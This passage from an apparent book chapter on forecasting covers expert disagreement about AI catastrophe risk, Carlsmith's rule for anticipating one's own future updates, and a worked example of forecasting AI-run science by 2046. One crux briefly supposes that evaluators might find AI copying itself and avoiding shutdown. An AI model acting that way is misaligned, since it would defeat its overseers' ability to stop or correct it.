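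The participants' main task was to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds about the larger issue. They wanted questions that would resolve by 2030. For each candidate, participants estimated how likely each answer was and what probability of catastrophe they would give after learning it. In Rosenberg and colleagues' example of a fairly good crux, a concerned person starts with a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe. She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the answer will lower her estimate to 6.2 per cent and an 80 per cent chance that it will raise it to 29.7 per cent.

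One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown without human help. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, while years of progress without one would make the concerned group less worried. Yet by the participants' own numbers, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 points to about 21.5, or by 5 per cent. Faster economic growth and better scores on many tests of ability were even weaker cruxes.

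Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. They disagreed mostly about speed. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. They differed little about whether powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically important mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88 per cent. The sceptics put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the concerned group at 40 per cent.

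Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to more general beliefs. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that many large animals died out after humans arrived. Either absurdity bias or a sensible prior could lead someone to the sceptics' starting point. Motives may have influenced both sides, but the project did not measure them. Its numbers date from 2023, before much of the progress described in the chapter on AI forecasts, so they may not reflect either group's view today.

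### Alexander's four suggestions

In a post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argued that everyone has to stop reasoning somewhere and trust a sense of the absurd. He then offered four ways to tell when to look further. He called them parts of a mediocre answer and hadn't tested any of them.

He began with calibration training, which for the scoffer means checking how often supposedly absurd things happen. This doesn't take many forecasts. Suppose someone gives a 1 per cent chance to each of thirty independent claims that will resolve within a year. If she is well calibrated, the chance that two or more will come true is only about 4 per cent. If such claims really come true one time in ten, the chance is 82 per cent, so she would probably discover her mistake. The tournaments support this practice for short-term questions, but the example of the weather forecasters is a reason not to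 assume that it will help with claims about 2046.

Next, he suggested letting other people challenge one's first impression, though he disliked this answer because it resembles telling a child with a maths problem to ask a grown-up. There is good evidence for it in one setting. Mellers et al. analysed the first two years of the same tournaments and found that working in teams improved forecasters' calibration and their ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Those teams shared a goal and soon learned who had been right. The sceptical and concerned groups in 2023 had neither advantage, which may be why talking helped them so little.

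Alexander also proposed that people occasionally investigate something they are completely sure about. If everyone did, somebody would eventually find the claims that people wrongly dismiss. If 1,000 people each picked one of 1,000 dismissed claims at random, each claim would have a 63 per cent chance of being picked at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). In practice, they would probably pick the same few famous claims, and whoever found a mistake would still have to convince the others. Nobody appears to have tried the proposal.

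His last suggestion was to ask why a claim has come to your attention. If you wonder for no reason whether a random number between one and a million will be 282,058, you can dismiss the idea at once. Neom deserved more thought because the Saudi government planned to spend $500 billion on it, and anyone who calls it absurd has to explain why the government would do that. Alexander's explanation was that the king is a megalomaniac whom people are afraid to contradict. He admitted that he hates this kind of argument, which appeals to other people's bias. It can still be useful if the listener treats it like the executives' warnings about AI and asks how often projects this large fail after governments announce them.

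### Should you be alarmed in advance?

In a 2023 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described people who became much more worried about AI each time a better model came out, even when they had expected the improvement. He thought many of them, including himself, were making a mistake in probability. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates she might have later, weighted by how likely each is.

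His example concerned GPT-6, which was then years away. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it will be frighteningly capable. If it is, she expects to put the chance of catastrophe at 50 per cent, and if it isn't, at 10 per cent. Her estimate now should be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

If she says 10 per cent today because the danger feels remote, her numbers contradict each other. Carlsmith found a similar contradiction in his own work. In 2021 he had put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5 per cent and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65 per cent. These estimates implied that if such AI arrived, he would put the danger at only about 8 per cent (5 ÷ 65). He realised he would be far more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his estimate.

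The same rule limits how much anyone can expect to change their mind. Suppose a sceptic gives a claim 1 per cent but thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that she will one day give it 10 per cent. Even if her estimate fell to zero in every other case, the average would be 3 per cent, so 1 per cent is too low. In general, a person should see at most a one-in-ten chance that her estimate will ever grow tenfold. Likewise, someone who is 99.99 per cent sure of catastrophe should see at most a 1 per cent chance of ever dropping to 99 per cent.

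Your current estimate should equal the average of the estimates you might hold later, weighted by how likely each is, but you can still sometimes predict which way it will probably move. Carlsmith borrowed an example from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat and think there is an 80 per cent chance of a waterfall ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your risk of dying is 8 per cent. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign to that effect a mile downstream. You will probably see no sign, and your estimate will then rise to 10 per cent. Expecting this rise is not a mistake, because the 20 per cent chance of dropping to zero balances it. Someone who expects to become slightly more worried about AI may be in the same position, but someone who expects to go from 1 per cent to 50 almost certainly isn't.

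The main objection is that people can foresee a change in their feelings without expecting any new evidence. Carlsmith raised it himself, using the example of a man who is afraid of flying. The man knows he will feel that a crash is likely once he is on board, but he shouldn't raise his estimate today, because boarding will tell him nothing new about the aircraft. Carlsmith called it a judgement call and said that he generally trusts his future self, who will know more. That trust is reasonable when the future self will have new facts, but less so when the machine has merely become easier to picture. Carroll's students judged an outcome more likely after imagining it, although they had learned nothing new.

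A person who can't tell whether her future alarm would be a response to real evidence can assign a probability to it. Suppose the woman in the GPT-6 example thinks there is an even chance that it would be, and that if it wouldn't, 10 per cent is the right estimate even for a frighteningly capable model. Her estimate for a frighteningly capable model should then be 30 per cent instead of 50, and her estimate today should be 26 per cent (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10%). An estimate of 10 per cent today would still be too low, but by much less than Carlsmith's original sum suggests. An enthusiast who expects an impressive demonstration to convince him that a cure is near should make the same correction.

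### One claim, step by step

The chemist can use several of these methods on the claim that machines will do all scientific research by the end of 2046. She first has to make the claim precise enough to score, so she decides it will count as true if people choose the question, plan the work or handle the equipment in fewer than one in twenty new studies.

A forecaster can check whether a radical claim violates known physical laws. The claim that machines could do scientific research violates none, since human brains are physical systems that already do it, though a ten-year study of ageing would still take ten years if a machine ran it. As with most radical claims, passing this check doesn't establish when the prediction will come true. The case for the check rests on logic, and no experiment shows that it improves forecasts.

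Then she looks for a base rate. Arb's scorers marked 40 per cent of the three science-fiction writers' difficult predictions correct, but only 6 per cent of Heinlein's. She doesn't know which record is the better comparison, so she settles on 15 per cent. The tournament training gives this step some experimental support, but only for questions about the near future.

She writes down 15 per cent before asking herself what she wants, and then easily sees that she wants the claim to be false. With the estimate on paper, she can't quietly lower it to suit her hopes, or raise it to prove how fair she is, without a reason she can name. The support for this step is indirect. Axt and To describe a hiring experiment in which people who committed to criteria in advance showed no gender bias, and Kunda reported that expecting to justify a judgement helps only if people know they will have to do so before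 they see the evidence. Nobody seems to have tested the step on forecasts.

Next she asks what she would expect to see if the claim were true and if it were false. She has been collecting failures of laboratory automation. She thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that she would find this many in 2026 if the claim were false, but also a 90 per cent chance if it were true, since new technology usually fails a lot at first. That gives a likelihood ratio of 0.95, so her collection should barely change her estimate. She puts the chance of AI progress as fast as she has seen at 90 per cent if the claim is true and 60 per cent if it is false, a ratio of 1.5. Together, the two ratios raise her estimate from 15 to 20 per cent. Considering the opposite has the best experimental support of any step here, though the experiments tested how people judge evidence, not how well they choose numbers like these.

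Finally, she records the 20 per cent. Her penalty under the logarithmic score will be 1.61 if the claim comes true and 0.22 if it doesn't. She will learn little about her judgement from a single score in 2046, so she adds a question for 2031, whether machines will by then run most routine work in laboratories like hers. She thinks there is an even chance that they will, and that she would give the main claim 40 per cent if they do and 10 per cent if they don't. These numbers average 25 per cent, not 20, so by Carlsmith's rule she has to change one of them. She decides that the chance for 2031 is only one in three, which makes the average 20.

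The evidence for recording forecasts is weaker than the practice's popularity suggests. Chang and colleagues found that forecasters who had taken part in an earlier year were not significantly more accurate, though those who returned to the same questions more often did better. But a written record does keep people from forgetting how often they were surprised, as happened to people who forecast the outcomes of Nixon's visits. If the chemist adds thirty questions that resolve within a year, she can start learning at forty-one, rather than at sixty, how well she judges what is absurd.
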